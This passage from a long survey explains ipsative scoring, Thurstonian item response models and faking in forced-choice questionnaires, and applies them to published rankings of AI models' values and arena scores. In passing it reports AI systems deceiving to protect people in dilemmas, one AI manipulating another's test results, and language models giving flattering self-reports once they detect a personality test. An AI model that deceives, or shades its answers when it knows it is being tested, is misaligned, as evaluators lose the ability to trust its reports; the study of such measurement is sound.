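| C | 5 | 8 | 7 | harmlessness, helpfulness, honesty |

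A researcher who cannot see these strengths gives the models dilemmas in which two of the values conflict, and each model always follows the stronger one. A and B then make identical choices, since both put honesty above the other two values and harmlessness above helpfulness. The resulting ranking can't show that A is far more honest than B.

Noise in the choices doesn't help distinguish A from B. In Thurstone's model and the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of a choice depends on the difference between two utilities, and these differences are the same for A and B. If the noise is also the same, A and B will have the same win rates and Elo points for each value.

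Comparing rankings can even reverse the actual difference between models. Honesty ranks last among Model C's values and first among B's, yet C is the more honest of the two. The researcher can correctly report that honesty is a higher priority for B than for C, but needs other information to determine how honest each model is. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares attribute this problem to the scoring, because item response models can recover trait levels from forced choices in suitable designs.

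### Published rankings of models' values

*Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contains the largest ranking of this kind. The researchers wrote 3,000 dilemmas, called AIRiskDilemmas, and gave them to more than 20 models. In one dilemma, an AI system finds that another AI has manipulated its test results, but exposing it would halt trials that are helping terminally ill patients. Each dilemma offers two actions, and a language model labelled the values behind each one, using 16 classes such as Truthfulness, Care and Privacy. When a model under test picks an action, that action's values win against the other action's values. The researchers used these wins to calculate an Elo rating for each value in each model.

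The ratings are ipsative for practical purposes. GPT-3.5 Turbo's 16 ratings, for example, add up to 16,015, or about 1,000 per value. The average would be about 1,000 whether a model expressed all the values strongly or not at all.

Such ratings can support claims about the order of values within a model, and several of the findings are of this kind. Privacy ranked first or second in all the flagship models, while Creativity, Adaptability and Learning ranked near the bottom. When Chiu and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet directly which of two values mattered more, Privacy ranked 14th for both models, although it came first in their choices between actions. Even the order within one model depends on the dilemmas, because a value wins more often if the writers happen to pair it with values that usually lose.

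Other findings compare a value's rank across models. Care is one of the top three values for Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3, but ranks 10th for GPT-4.1 and 11th for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A value's rank depends on the ratings of the model's other values, so these ranks don't show that Gemini cares more about people than GPT-4.1 does. Care's ratings in the two models are much closer than its ranks, at 1,017 for Gemini and 1,000 for GPT-4.1. A 17-point lead over an average value means winning about 52 percent of the time. Because Gemini's ratings are bunched together, that small lead places Care above many other values. Care has a higher rating in GPT-3.5 Turbo than in Gemini, at 1,029, but ranks only joint seventh there.

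Chiu and colleagues illustrate the difference with a dilemma about an AI writing teacher who finds a hidden cry for help in a student's essay. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3 chose to report it, and the other two models did not. This is a valid comparison of the models' choices. But a model may report the essay because it gives a lot of weight to Care or because it gives little to Privacy, and the choice doesn't show which.

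They also correlated the ratings of each value with 28 models' scores on HarmBench, a test of whether models resist requests for harmful content. Higher scores mean safer models.

| Value | Correlation with HarmBench score |
|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.51 |
| Truthfulness | 0.43 |
| Respect | 0.40 |
| Care | −0.48 |
| Learning | −0.49 |
| Sustainability | −0.55 |

These are the six correlations that reached statistical significance. All 16 add up to −0.01, close to the zero that the algebra predicts, although the algebra strictly applies to covariances and these are rank correlations. If some values correlated positively with safety, others had to correlate negatively. The ratings may still be useful for prediction, as Chiu and colleagues propose, just as Clemans's ipsative scores predicted grades, but they don't show that caring makes a model less safe. Care could be equally strong in all 28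 models and still correlate negatively with safety if the safer models gave more weight to Privacy. Mechanical knowledge appeared to be a handicap for the same reason.

Chiu and colleagues also have evidence about Care that does not rely on the ratings. Actions associated with Care were 1.69 times as likely to involve deception as other actions. But this result describes the actions, and in the dilemmas deception is often the way to protect somebody.

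*How AI Systems Think About Education* (Autenrieth, 2026), a smaller study of educational values, deals mostly with one model. GPT-5.1 chose between 144 classroom scenarios in every possible pairing, with each pairing repeated ten times. Scenarios about emotional aspects of learning won 60 percent of their comparisons, and those about preparing learners for advanced AI won 41 percent. These results are sound as statements about GPT-5.1's priorities, but the study left comparisons with other models to future work.

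The study compares GPT-5.1 with 23 human experts, who rated the underlying principles from 1 to 9. The experts gave a median rating of 9 in seven of the eight areas, including preparation for advanced AI. A forced choice would not have let them rate so many areas equally highly. GPT-5.1 may also consider preparation for advanced AI very important but consider the other areas more important, so its 41 percent doesn't show that it disagrees with the experts' 9. Comparing their priorities would require giving the experts the same forced choices as the model.

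Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, asked ten models which of two people, each described by one act, is morally better. They then averaged the acts' Elo ratings within five areas of morality. Acts concerning authority rated highest in eight models, and acts concerning sanctity, or purity, rated lowest in all ten. Every act started at 1,000, so each model's ratings average about 1,000 across all acts. The care ratings of 1,005 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 986 for Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore don't measure how much either model values care overall. The order of areas within a model also needs caution, because the acts include both good deeds and serious wrongs, and an area with milder wrongs will score higher.

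The constraint can arise without Elo ratings. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) scores each of four values by its average win rate against the other three. If every dilemma has a winner, the four rates must average 50 percent for any model.

### Scoring the same choices differently

Because the constraint comes from the scoring, researchers can sometimes avoid it without changing the questions. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch and added short ethical reflections to some of the training text. They then scored the models' choices on AIRiskDilemmas in two ways.

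The first score was a ranking of the 16 values. Models that had learned from the reflections throughout training put Truthfulness and Justice highest, while the others favoured Learning and Creativity. This shows that priorities changed, but not whether truthfulness became stronger or the other values became weaker. The second score was the share of dilemmas in which a model picked an action labelled as risky. Among the larger models, this share was 19 percentage points lower for those trained on the reflections throughout than for those that received them only near the end. This score is not ipsative, since a model can choose the safe action every time without losing points elsewhere, so it allows a direct comparison of how often models take risks in this set of dilemmas.

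Models can also legitimately be compared on individual dilemmas, but an even split between the options need not reflect neutrality. Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, put 18 dilemmas to nine models and switched the order of the options. They found that opposite choices by two models usually reflect a real disagreement. In one dilemma, however, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" all 20 times in each order, so each option got exactly half of its choices.

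Another solution is to rate each value separately. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) collected twelve models' written answers to requests that bring two values into conflict. A language model scored every answer from 0 to 6 on each value, using descriptions of strongly supportive and strongly opposed answers. An answer that serves both values can score high on both, and all twelve models can score high on the same value. But the results depend on how the scoring model applies the scale, which is the kind of problem that led psychologists to forced choice.

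### Whether an arena score is ipsative

Arena scores seem at first to have the same defect. If every model in a closed pool meets every other equally often, the average win rate is always 50 percent, because each win is another model's loss. All the models could improve by the same amount without any win rate changing. Elo points also need a fixed reference. For instance, the game leaderboard in *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026) ties the scores of 39 models to the average of an earlier group.

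Arena scores have a constant total over models, whereas an ipsative questionnaire fixes the total over one respondent's traits. A fixed total over models doesn't prevent comparisons between them, just as people's IQ scores can be compared even though they average 100 by design. In Cattell's terms, an arena score is normative, since it places a model relative to other models. If outside judges prefer model A's answers to model B's, A gets the higher score, which is a comparison between respondents that the ranking of values could not support.

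The algebra doesn't limit how strongly arena scores can correlate, across models, with other measures of quality. Nor does a high score in one category force a low score in another. The same model can lead in coding, writing and mathematics, whereas no model can have a rating far above 1,000 for all 16 of Chiu and colleagues' values. Each category's scores still depend on the pool of models, so a model that scores higher in coding than in writing is further ahead of its rivals in coding, but may still write better than it codes.

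The resemblance is exact if we treat the voters as the respondents. A voter who compares three models in all three pairings gives three wins in total, whether they like all the models or none of them. Across such voters, the models' win counts are therefore ipsative, and the zero sums apply again. If older voters give one model more wins than younger voters do, they must give some other model fewer. *Ipsative Data* analyses a similar table, in which raters judge a set of stimuli, and reaches very different conclusions depending on the point of view taken.

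Arena's overall ranking avoids this problem because it does not score voters, but rankings for separate groups of voters are vulnerable to it. If a model scores higher among programmers than among lawyers, programmers may think more highly of it than lawyers do, or they may think less of its competitors. Their choices between pairs of answers are compatible with both explanations. Votes for "both are bad" could help to distinguish them because those votes depend on an absolute standard.

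## Thurstonian item response models: when choices reveal absolute levels

Two respondents who order their traits in the same way can get identical ipsative scores even if one has far more of every trait. To tell them apart, psychologists need choices that the two would make differently and a model that connects choices with trait levels. The best-established model for ordinary personality statements is Thurstonian IRT, which Brown and Maydeu-Olivares (2011) introduced in *Item Response Modeling of Forced-Choice Questionnaires* by building personality traits into Thurstone's law of comparative judgment.

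### From a trait to a choice

Thurstone gave each option a typical utility plus a random error. In Thurstonian IRT, a statement's typical utility also depends on who is answering. If statement 1 measures trait a, its utility for a respondent is

u₁ = m₁ + λ₁a + e₁

The intercept m₁ is the statement's utility for someone with an average level of the trait. The loading λ₁ is the change in utility per unit of the trait. The error e₁ covers everything else, such as a reaction to the exact wording or a passing mood. "I keep my paperwork in order" fits careful people better than careless ones, so it has a positive loading on conscientiousness, while "I struggle to organize my paperwork" has a negative loading. Psychologists call the sign of the loading the statement's keying.

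Suppose that statement 2 measures another trait, b, so that its utility is m₂ + λ₂b + e₂. The respondent picks statement 1 if u₁ − u₂ is above zero. If the errors are independent and normal, with variances v₁ and v₂, this happens with probability

P(1 over 2) = Φ( (m₁ − m₂ + λ₁a − λ₂b) / √(v₁ + v₂) )

Only the difference between the two intercepts affects the choice, so the model replaces them with one number for each pair, called the threshold. If the threshold is zero, a respondent with average traits is equally likely to pick either statement.

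As in other item response models, the software estimates the thresholds and loadings from many people's answers. The share of respondents who prefer each statement in a pair largely determines that pair's threshold. The loadings come from patterns across pairs. Suppose people who prefer "I am careful over detail" to "I manage to relax easily" also tend to prefer a statement about planning to one about enjoying company. Being careful and planning then probably depend on the same trait, and the stronger the pattern, the higher the loadings. These patterns also show how the traits correlate with each other. To score a respondent, the software combines their choices with the distribution of traits in the population. When a respondent has made few choices, this pulls extreme scores towards the average.

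Choices alone don't determine the units, so the researcher sets them by convention. The researcher sets each trait's average to 0 and its standard deviation to 1 among respondents, so a score of 1 is one standard deviation above average. The researcher also fixes the variances of some errors. In blocks of three or four statements, each statement has the same loading in every pair it belongs to.

Stark, Chernyshenko and Drasgow proposed a different model in 2005. As Brown and Maydeu-Olivares explain, it treats a choice as accepting one statement and rejecting the other, and assumes that the respondent judges each statement independently. Suppose a respondent would accept statement 1 with probability 0.8 and statement 2 with probability 0.5. The probability of accepting only statement 1 is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and the probability of accepting only statement 2 is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, so the model predicts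 that the respondent chooses statement 1 with probability 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8. The model also allows for statements such as "My attention to detail is about average", which both very careful and very careless people reject. Its users normally estimate each statement's features beforehand from ordinary ratings, whereas Thurstonian IRT can estimate them from the forced choices themselves. Brown later put both models into a common framework. She showed that the zero point of the traits is generally identifiable in either model, and that much the same rules determine how accurate the scores are.

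### Keying and the overall level

The probability formula shows which choices reveal a respondent's overall level. The table gives the probability that each of three respondents chooses the statement about trait a. The first respondent is a standard deviation above average on both traits, the second is a standard deviation below average on both, and the third is high on a and low on b. To keep the arithmetic simple, the threshold is 0 and the two error variances add up to 1.

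| Loadings on a and b | High on both (1, 1) | Low on both (−1, −1) | High on a, low on b (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 50% | 50% | 97.7% |
| 1 and 0.5 | 69.1% | 30.9% | 93.3% |
| 1 and −1 | 97.7% | 2.3% | 50% |

When both statements are positively keyed and equally strong, the levels cancel. The high and low respondents each pick either statement half the time, so even a thousand such pairs would not distinguish them. If the statement about b is negatively keyed, the high respondent almost always picks the statement about a, and the low respondent almost never does.

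The pair with loadings of 1 and 1 therefore measures the difference a − b, while the pair with loadings of 1 and −1 measures the sum a + b. A questionnaire with both kinds of pairs can determine the level of each trait. For example, if a − b is 0 and a + b is 2, both traits must be 1. Two positively keyed statements with different loadings, as in the middle row, also provide some information about the level, but much less.

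Brown and Maydeu-Olivares (2011) tested this by simulating 1,000 respondents with known levels of two traits. When all the statements were positively keyed, estimated and true scores correlated at about 0.6 if the traits were unrelated and only about 0.35 if the traits correlated at 0.5. Doubling the pairs from 12 to 24 helped little. When half the pairs combined statements with opposite keying, estimated and true scores correlated at about 0.87 for 12 pairs and 0.92 for 24, regardless of how the traits were related.

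Measuring more traits also helps, as it does when psychologists simply count choices. Schulte, Holling and Bürkner (2020) explain why in *Can High-Dimensional Questionnaires Resolve the Ipsativity Issue of Forced-Choice Response Formats?* Someone might have an extremely high level of one trait and a slightly lower, but still high, level of another. If a questionnaire covers only these two traits, the second loses every comparison and appears very low. If it covers 30, the second trait still loses to the first but beats most of the others, so its score is more realistic.

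Brown and Maydeu-Olivares obtained the following correlations between estimated and true scores for five traits whose correlations with one another averaged about zero. All the versions used 60 statements but grouped them differently.

| Block size | Comparisons in the questionnaire | All positively keyed | Mixed keying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 60 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 90 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

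Going from 60 to 90 comparisons hardly improved the positively keyed version. For positively keyed blocks of four, the usual model-based estimate of reliability (the share of the variation in scores that reflects true differences between respondents) was 0.91, but the actual figure was about 0.75. An analyst who doesn't know the true traits can therefore greatly overestimate how precise the scores are in such designs.

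### A customer-service questionnaire scored again

In their 2012 article, Brown and Maydeu-Olivares applied the model to the Customer Contact Styles Questionnaire, a commercial questionnaire for sales and customer-service staff. It measures 16 traits with 128 statements in blocks of four, such as "needs to beat the opposition" and "is eager to help others out". All the statements are positively keyed, so the design is not ideal for recovering levels. But respondents rate the four statements in each block before marking the most and least fitting, so the researchers could compare ratings and choices from the same 610 people.

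They also had data from 219 call-centre operators, including each operator's performance bonus. They scored these operators using the thresholds and loadings they had estimated from the 610.

| | Summed ratings | Counted choices (ipsative) | Choices scored with Thurstonian IRT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents' averages over the 16 traits, in standard deviations | −1.56 to 1.44 | −0.13 to 0.12 | −1.22 to 1.03 |
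| Average correlation between traits | 0.22 | −0.07 | 0.12 |
| Median estimated reliability | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Average correlation with the bonus | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.09 |

With ipsative scores, each person's average across the traits was close to zero. Thurstonian IRT let some people score high on nearly all the traits and others low on nearly all of them. The ipsative scores also had misleading negative correlations with the bonus, −0.21 for flexibility and −0.13 for persuasiveness, as if both traits hurt performance in a call centre. With Thurstonian IRT these correlations were −0.05 and −0.03, and all five statistically significant correlations were positive.

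The order of respondents on each trait changed less. The median correlation was 0.68 between ipsative scores and summed ratings, and 0.70 when the researchers used IRT for both formats. Someone who only wanted to know which applicants were the most analytical would have gained little from IRT. It mainly improved whole profiles, which moved closer to the profiles from ratings.

The average correlation between traits and the average correlation with the bonus both ended up a bit more than halfway from the ipsative figure to the figure for ratings. It is hard to tell from these data whether the remaining gap is an error in the choice scores, because ratings have biases of their own. Someone who rates everything generously will raise the correlations between all the traits. In a possible example from the 2011 paper, 438 volunteers answered a Big Five questionnaire in both formats, and agreeableness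 and openness correlated at 0.41 in the ratings but only 0.15 in the choices. Both traits sound attractive, so Brown and Maydeu-Olivares suspected that some people had exaggerated both in their ratings.

### Tests against known traits

Brown and Maydeu-Olivares concluded in 2012 that the problem of ipsative forced-choice data had been "effectively solved". Bürkner, Schulte and Holling were less optimistic because a test for job applicants has to resist faking, which usually rules out mixed keying. If a high level of a trait is desirable, a negatively keyed statement describes the undesirable end. Applicants can easily see this and nearly all of them will avoid the statement, so the block also provides less information than it does in the simulations.

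Bürkner, Schulte and Holling (2019) therefore examined how well the model works when every block has the same keying. In *On the Statistical and Practical Limitations of Thurstonian IRT Models*, they simulated respondents ranking blocks of three statements. The table shows some of the reliabilities they found, all for statements with high loadings.

| Traits | Blocks per trait | Correlation between traits | Same keying within blocks | Mixed keying |
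|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | all 0.3 | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 27 | all 0 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 27 | all 0.3 | 0.73 | 0.96 |
| 30 | 9 | all 0 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| 30 | 9 | all 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| 30 | 9 | as in a commercial questionnaire | 0.91 | 0.92 |

With up to five traits and same-keyed blocks, they considered the scores too inaccurate for practical use. Even where reliability looked acceptable, the errors for individual respondents were large and the estimated correlations between traits were too low. With 30 traits whose correlations were partly positive and partly negative, as in a real questionnaire, the scores were accurate. They advised using the model in high-stakes tests only when the test measures many traits.

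When 30 traits all correlated at 0.3 and the blocks were same-keyed, the estimated correlations were 0.30 too low on average, so traits that rise and fall together appeared unrelated. Bürkner and colleagues considered such uniformly positive correlations quite unrealistic for human personality. They are more plausible for AI models, since some developers may train their models more thoroughly on every value.

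A year later, the same three researchers found that even 30 traits may not be enough. The 2019 simulations had assumed loadings between 0.65 and 0.95, but Schulte and colleagues found an average loading of about 0.5 in a widely used personality questionnaire. Simulations with such loadings gave reliabilities below 0.80. With same-keyed blocks, 30 traits and 1,000 respondents, the typical error was still 0.46 standard deviations. The 95 percent margin for an average person's score would then be about 0.9 standard deviations either way, a range that contains 63 percent of the population.

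Schulte and colleagues also compared each simulated person's true average across all the traits with the average estimated from their choices. Ipsative scores lose this average completely. With same-keyed blocks, the correlation between true and estimated averages never exceeded 0.85, and it was low when the traits were unrelated. They concluded that the scores remain partly ipsative, and that most of the information about levels comes from the correlations between traits.

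In that case, the model estimates a respondent's level from the shape of their profile. If most traits rise together while anxiety falls, someone whose anxiety is far below their other traits is probably high on those traits. But if every pair of traits correlates equally, whether at 0 or at 0.3, the shape carries no information about the level. The inference also assumes that the respondent resembles the population in which researchers estimated the correlations.

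### The trade-off with faking

Data from real respondents show similar limits. In *It's All Relative*, Chawota, Speer and colleagues (2026) compared forced-choice questionnaires with matching rating questionnaires in 49 independent samples. The traits correlated less in the forced-choice versions, as they do when scores are ipsative, but the size of the effect varied widely and most questionnaires were only partly ipsative. Scoring with item response models made the scores less ipsative than counting choices did, but removed the problem fully only when some blocks contained statements that differed in desirability.

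The more ipsative questionnaires measured their intended traits less well, but average scores on them rose less when people faked. Chawota and colleagues therefore describe a trade-off between two aims of forced choice, measuring traits well and resisting faking. Kleinbub and Seitz (2026), in *When Perceptions of Social Desirability Differ*, also consider truly normative scores still hard to achieve with Thurstonian models.

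The probability formula shows why the two aims conflict. A respondent who wants to make a good impression raises the utility of desirable statements and lowers that of undesirable ones. Actually having a high level of every desirable trait has the same effect. If two statements are equally desirable and equally strong, both effects cancel. If only one is desirable, both effects influence the choice and can't be separated using the choice alone. A questionnaire can therefore be designed to measure how favourable the respondent's overall picture is, or to ignore it, but the choices alone won't show whether that picture is accurate.

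A compromise may still be good enough in practice. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Mixed-Keying or Desirability-Matching in the Construction of Forced-Choice Measures?* They built four questionnaires from the same statements, varying the amount of mixed keying and how strictly they matched statements on desirability. More than 2,000 people recruited online answered one of the questionnaires honestly. Three months later, the researchers invited them to answer again as if applying for their dream job.

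All four versions were about equally reliable in the honest condition, which the simulations would not have suggested. Versions with stricter matching were harder to fake, while versions with more mixed blocks agreed better with ratings of the same statements. Some of this better agreement may come from a shared bias, since a generous view of oneself affects both ratings and mixed blocks. Li and colleagues concluded that a questionnaire can be adequate in both respects. They cite an earlier simulation in which making 20 percent of the blocks mixed was enough for reliable scores if the statements measured their traits well, with little gain beyond 60 percent. Participants in Li and colleagues' study were pretending to apply for a job, so real applicants with more to lose might exploit the mixed blocks more.

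### More honest than others, or honest enough

Even perfectly recovered levels would not show whether an AI model is honest enough to be trusted with a task. The scores are normative, because the respondents' average defines zero and their spread defines the unit. If researchers calibrated an honesty questionnaire on 200 AI models and the scores were normally distributed, a model that scored 1.5 would be more honest than about 93 percent of the others. It might still often mislead its users if nearly all of the 200 did.

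A criterion-referenced score would instead show whether a model meets a fixed standard, such as misleading users in fewer than one of every thousand conversations. To derive such a score from a questionnaire, researchers would have to test separately how often models at each questionnaire score mislead people, and someone would have to decide what rate is acceptable. A direct count of harmful choices is a more natural starting point, since a developer can set a limit for it in advance. The second score that Minder and colleagues used, the share of dilemmas in which a model took the risky action, is closer to this kind of count.

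Recalibrating the questionnaire on newer models would also hide any improvement they all shared. If the researchers kept the old thresholds and loadings, a questionnaire with mixed keying could detect the improvement. But it would measure the change relative to the old average, which would still not be a standard of acceptable behaviour.

Calibration requires more respondents than AI researchers usually have. Schulte and colleagues found that accuracy was worse in some conditions with 100 respondents and stopped improving between 100 and 300. Chiu and colleagues had only 28 models for their comparison with safety scores, and many models are closely related. Asking one model the same questions 300 times gives a more precise estimate of its choice probabilities, but it can't replace asking 300 models, because the loadings have to be estimated from differences between respondents.

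Okada and colleagues worked around the shortage by having each model play 50 invented characters. The resulting loadings reflect differences between characters and may not be the same when models answer as themselves. Using loadings from human samples carries a similar risk. For example, keeping paperwork in order is a sign of conscientiousness in people, but an AI model has no paperwork, so its response to a statement about paperwork may depend mostly on how it was trained to describe itself.

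### Judging AI models on several attributes

An arena vote provides even less of the information that Thurstonian IRT requires. The voter picks the better answer overall and doesn't choose between statements about separate attributes. An AI model that wins 60 percent of its votes may be more accurate than its rivals, clearer, or a little of both. Thurstonian IRT cannot split that overall preference into several scores, however many votes there are, because nothing in a vote links it to a particular attribute.

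One remedy is to ask the judge for a separate verdict on each attribute, such as which of two answers is more accurate, which is clearer, and which is safer. Each question produces its own Bradley–Terry scale, so the scores are not ipsative and this design doesn't need Thurstonian IRT. Its weakness is the halo effect, since a judge who finds one answer clearer could also rate it more accurate for that reason.

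Forcing judges to choose between attributes could reduce the halo. The judge would see a single answer and decide which of two statements describes it better, such as "It gets the facts right" or "It is easy to follow". The line managers in Bartram's study described their staff in much the same way. In the model, the answer replaces the respondent, and its traits are accuracy and clarity.

To recover levels from such choices, designers would need several statements for each attribute and a trial run to estimate the statements' thresholds and loadings. As a rough guide to size, Brown and Maydeu-Olivares's simulated questionnaires had 12 statements for each of five attributes, arranged in 20 blocks of three. The trial run would also need hundreds of answers of varying quality. Collecting these is easier than finding hundreds of AI models, because each model can write any number of answers and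 its score on an attribute can be the average over them.

Some of the pairs should have opposite keying, such as "It gets the facts right" and "It is hard to follow". If the judge has no interest in the result, the statements don't need to be matched for desirability, so there is no trade-off with faking. There is still a trade-off with leniency. A lenient judge will tend to pick the favourable statement in an opposite-keyed pair, just as they would if the answer were really good on both attributes. Same-keyed pairs cancel leniency, but they also cancel the answer's overall quality.

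If several judges describe the same answers and each judge describes many, the model can separate leniency from the answers' quality by including a leniency term for each judge. This only captures differences between judges. A leniency they all share would raise the estimated quality of every answer, and the model couldn't distinguish it from higher average quality.

The full design requires 20 blocks per answer, compared with one vote in an arena. It makes little sense for someone who only wants to know which AI model people prefer. A developer who needs to know whether a new version became clearer but less accurate would learn more from it, although collecting separate verdicts on clarity and accuracy is a simpler first step.

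## Resistance to faking: people and language models answering about themselves

Forced choice resists faking mainly by making respondents choose between statements that are similarly desirable. Estimates of how well it works vary widely. Language models also give flattering answers about themselves, and researchers have begun to test whether forced choice reduces this.

### The argument in four steps

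The case for matched statements runs as follows:

1. The respondent wants to make a good impression.
2. The two statements in a pair make an equally good impression.
3. The wish to impress therefore can't decide the choice.
4. The respondent's traits therefore decide it.

In a utility model, faking adds one term to the comparison. Suppose that raters have scored how desirable each statement sounds, giving g₁ and g₂, and that each point of desirability adds w to a statement's utility for a respondent who wants to impress. The choice then depends on the sign of

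(difference due to traits) + w(g₁ − g₂) + error

An honest respondent has a w of zero. Desirability matching makes the other factor, g₁ − g₂, as small as possible, so even a large w has little effect.

The table shows the result for a respondent who would choose each statement half the time when answering honestly. It assumes that w is 0.5 error standard deviations per rating point. The ratings are on a scale from 1 to 9 and come from Okada and colleagues, except for those in the last row, which are invented.

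| Pair | Gap in desirability | Chance of choosing the more desirable statement |
|---|---|---|
| "Complete tasks successfully" and "Often feel blue" | 7.37 | over 99.9% |
| "Can say things beautifully" and "Believe that others have good intentions" | 0.18 | 54% |
| "Do things according to a plan" and "Have a vivid imagination" | 0 | 50% |
| The same pair for an accounting job, if raters gave 8.5 and 5.5 | 3 | 93% |

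### Desirable for which job, and to whom

The last row shows the argument's most practical weakness. Raters usually judge how desirable a statement is for people in general, but applicants want to look right for a particular job. Planning and imagination may be equally admirable in general, but an applicant for an accounting job will see at once which to pick.

Cao (2016), in *Examining the fakability of forced-choice individual differences measures*, studied faking in 1,559 people using questionnaires about vocational interests. When people answered with a target job in mind, they consistently exaggerated their interest in that kind of work. Forced choice reduced the exaggeration of other interests but not of the matching one, which employers care about most. The obvious remedy is to collect desirability ratings separately for each job, but this makes a general-purpose questionnaire harder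 to build.

Matching statements by their average ratings also hides disagreement between people. Suppose half the raters give one statement a 9 and the other half give it a 7, while everybody gives a second statement an 8. Both statements average 8, but no rater finds them equally desirable. When these people fake, half will lean towards the first statement and half towards the second, which will change individual scores but not the average.

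Besides stricter matching, designers can change the block size. Li (2024), in *Forced-choice personality measurement to reduce faking in personnel selection*, examined what makes individual blocks easy to fake and found that larger blocks may be harder to fake. The benefit was greater when respondents marked only the most and least fitting statements than when they ranked them all. It was also greater when the statements were less desirable overall.

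When two statements sound equally good, respondents can't choose between them by which makes the better impression, but that doesn't mean they will choose by their real traits. A respondent who cares only about making an impression has no reason to think about those traits, and might choose at random or always take the first statement. Their scores would then show no inflation but would also contain no information about them. A small rise in average scores is therefore not enough to show that a questionnaire still works when people fake. Researchers also need to check whether the scores still measure the trait or predict anything.

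### Why the estimates range from 0.06 to 1.27

Psychologists usually express inflation as the difference between the average faked and honest scores, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. A value of 0.5 means the average faker scores higher than about 69 percent of honest respondents. Three meta-analyses, which combine results from many earlier studies, give very different values for forced choice.

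*Does Forcing Reduce Faking?* (Cao and Drasgow, 2019) compared scores from low-stakes situations with scores from real or simulated high-stakes ones and found almost no inflation overall (0.06). A 2021 meta-analysis of 82 independent samples reported results for each Big Five trait. In its best-known comparison, conscientiousness scores were inflated by 1.27 on ipsative questionnaires and by 0.49 on "quasi-ipsative" ones, in which a high score on one trait only partly limits the others. *Comparing Forced-Choice and Single-Stimulus Personality Scores on a Level Playing Field* (Speer, Wegmeyer and colleagues, 2023) included only studies that used matching questionnaires in both formats.

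| Meta-analysis | What it compared | Forced choice | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and Drasgow | Low and high stakes, all traits | 0.06 | |
| The 2021 meta-analysis | The same people answering honestly and faking, conscientiousness only | 0.49 (quasi-ipsative), 1.27 (ipsative) | |
| Speer and colleagues | Honest and faked answers, all traits | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| Speer and colleagues | Honest and faked answers, traits desirable in the situation | 0.61 | 0.99 |

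Part of the spread comes from averaging over traits. Applicants exaggerate the traits that matter for the job and may neglect the rest, and Cao and Drasgow found larger inflation for traits highly relevant to the job. With purely ipsative scores, the raw changes across all scales add up to zero however much people fake. The overall figure can therefore be near zero even when there is considerable faking on the scales an employer looks at.

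A few very large samples also strongly influence Cao and Drasgow's results. According to the 2021 meta-analysis, one study of a US Army test contributed more than 120,000 people to their data. The study's supposedly honest group took the test alongside real selection tests, and nobody told them that the results were only for research. If they were also trying to impress, the comparison would show little score inflation whatever the test's format. Cao and Drasgow report that some of their findings about test design change when they leave out large samples.

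At the other extreme, studies that ask the same people to answer honestly and then to fake tend to produce large effects. Participants know what the experimenter wants, while real applicants may fear getting caught or see themselves as honest. The 2021 figures are also higher because they include a correction for unreliable measurement, which raised the effect for ipsative questionnaires from the observed 1.08 to 1.27.

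Speer and colleagues' estimates are the best guide to the effect of the forced-choice format itself, because their two questionnaires differ in little else. They estimate that forced choice removes about 45 percent of score inflation overall and 38 percent for the traits people have most reason to fake. This reduction is useful, but employers who use such a test should still expect applicants to have inflated their scores.

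### Whether ipsative questionnaires are easier to fake

The 2021 meta-analysis recommends quasi-ipsative questionnaires as the most resistant to faking. That advice sits badly with the later finding by Chawota and colleagues that average scores rise less on more ipsative questionnaires. It also sits badly with some of the 2021 results themselves, because the comparison of 1.27 with 0.49 comes from only one type of study. The other types point the opposite way:

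| How the studies measured faking of conscientiousness | Ipsative | Quasi-ipsative |
|---|---|---|
| The same people, honest and faking | 1.27 (366 people) | 0.49 (3,332 people) |
| Separate honest and faking groups | 0.20 (588 people) | 0.64 (5,214 people) |
| Real applicants | 0.15 (912 people) | 0.43 (93,840 people) |

The 1.27 comes from six small samples. When the meta-analysis pools all study types, conscientiousness rises by 0.32 on ipsative questionnaires and 0.43 on quasi-ipsative ones. Cao and Drasgow had also found normative scoring more resistant, but the 2021 reviewers say that some of the questionnaires Cao and Drasgow classed as normative were quasi-ipsative.

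Chawota and colleagues measured how ipsative each questionnaire was in practice instead of relying on such labels. They compared the correlations between its scales with those in a matching rating questionnaire. A simple explanation for their result is that trying to look good on every trait can't raise every ipsative score. The same constraint also hides real differences in overall level, so it is a poor reason to prefer ipsative scores.

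### Whether faked answers still measure anything

Speer and colleagues also found that when people answered both formats honestly, their forced-choice and rating scores correlated at 0.73. When they faked the forced-choice questionnaire, the correlation fell to 0.59. Faking therefore changed how respondents ranked as well as their average score, as one would expect if people differ in how much they fake and in what they think sounds good.

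Scores from the two formats predicted outcomes such as job performance about equally well overall, but forced-choice scores predicted them better when people faked. This is stronger evidence for the format than a small shift in average scores, because random answers would not have predicted the outcomes.

Forced choice did not show this advantage in Cao's experiment, where faking weakened the predictions from interest scores just as much as it did with ratings. In another meta-analysis, covering 80 paired samples, Speer, Delacruz and colleagues found that personality scores from people with a motive to fake kept 64 to 72 percent of their usual correlation with outcomes. Faking thus weakens personality tests without making them useless, and forced choice probably recovers some of the loss.

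### Nine language models making a good impression

The argument for matched statements applies to AI models when they answer questions about themselves, though not to arena voters. It holds even if a model doesn't want anything, because training that makes flattering answers more likely has the same effect on the choice as a wish to impress. Okada and colleagues cite earlier research in which language models moved towards socially desirable profiles once they could tell they were taking a personality test.

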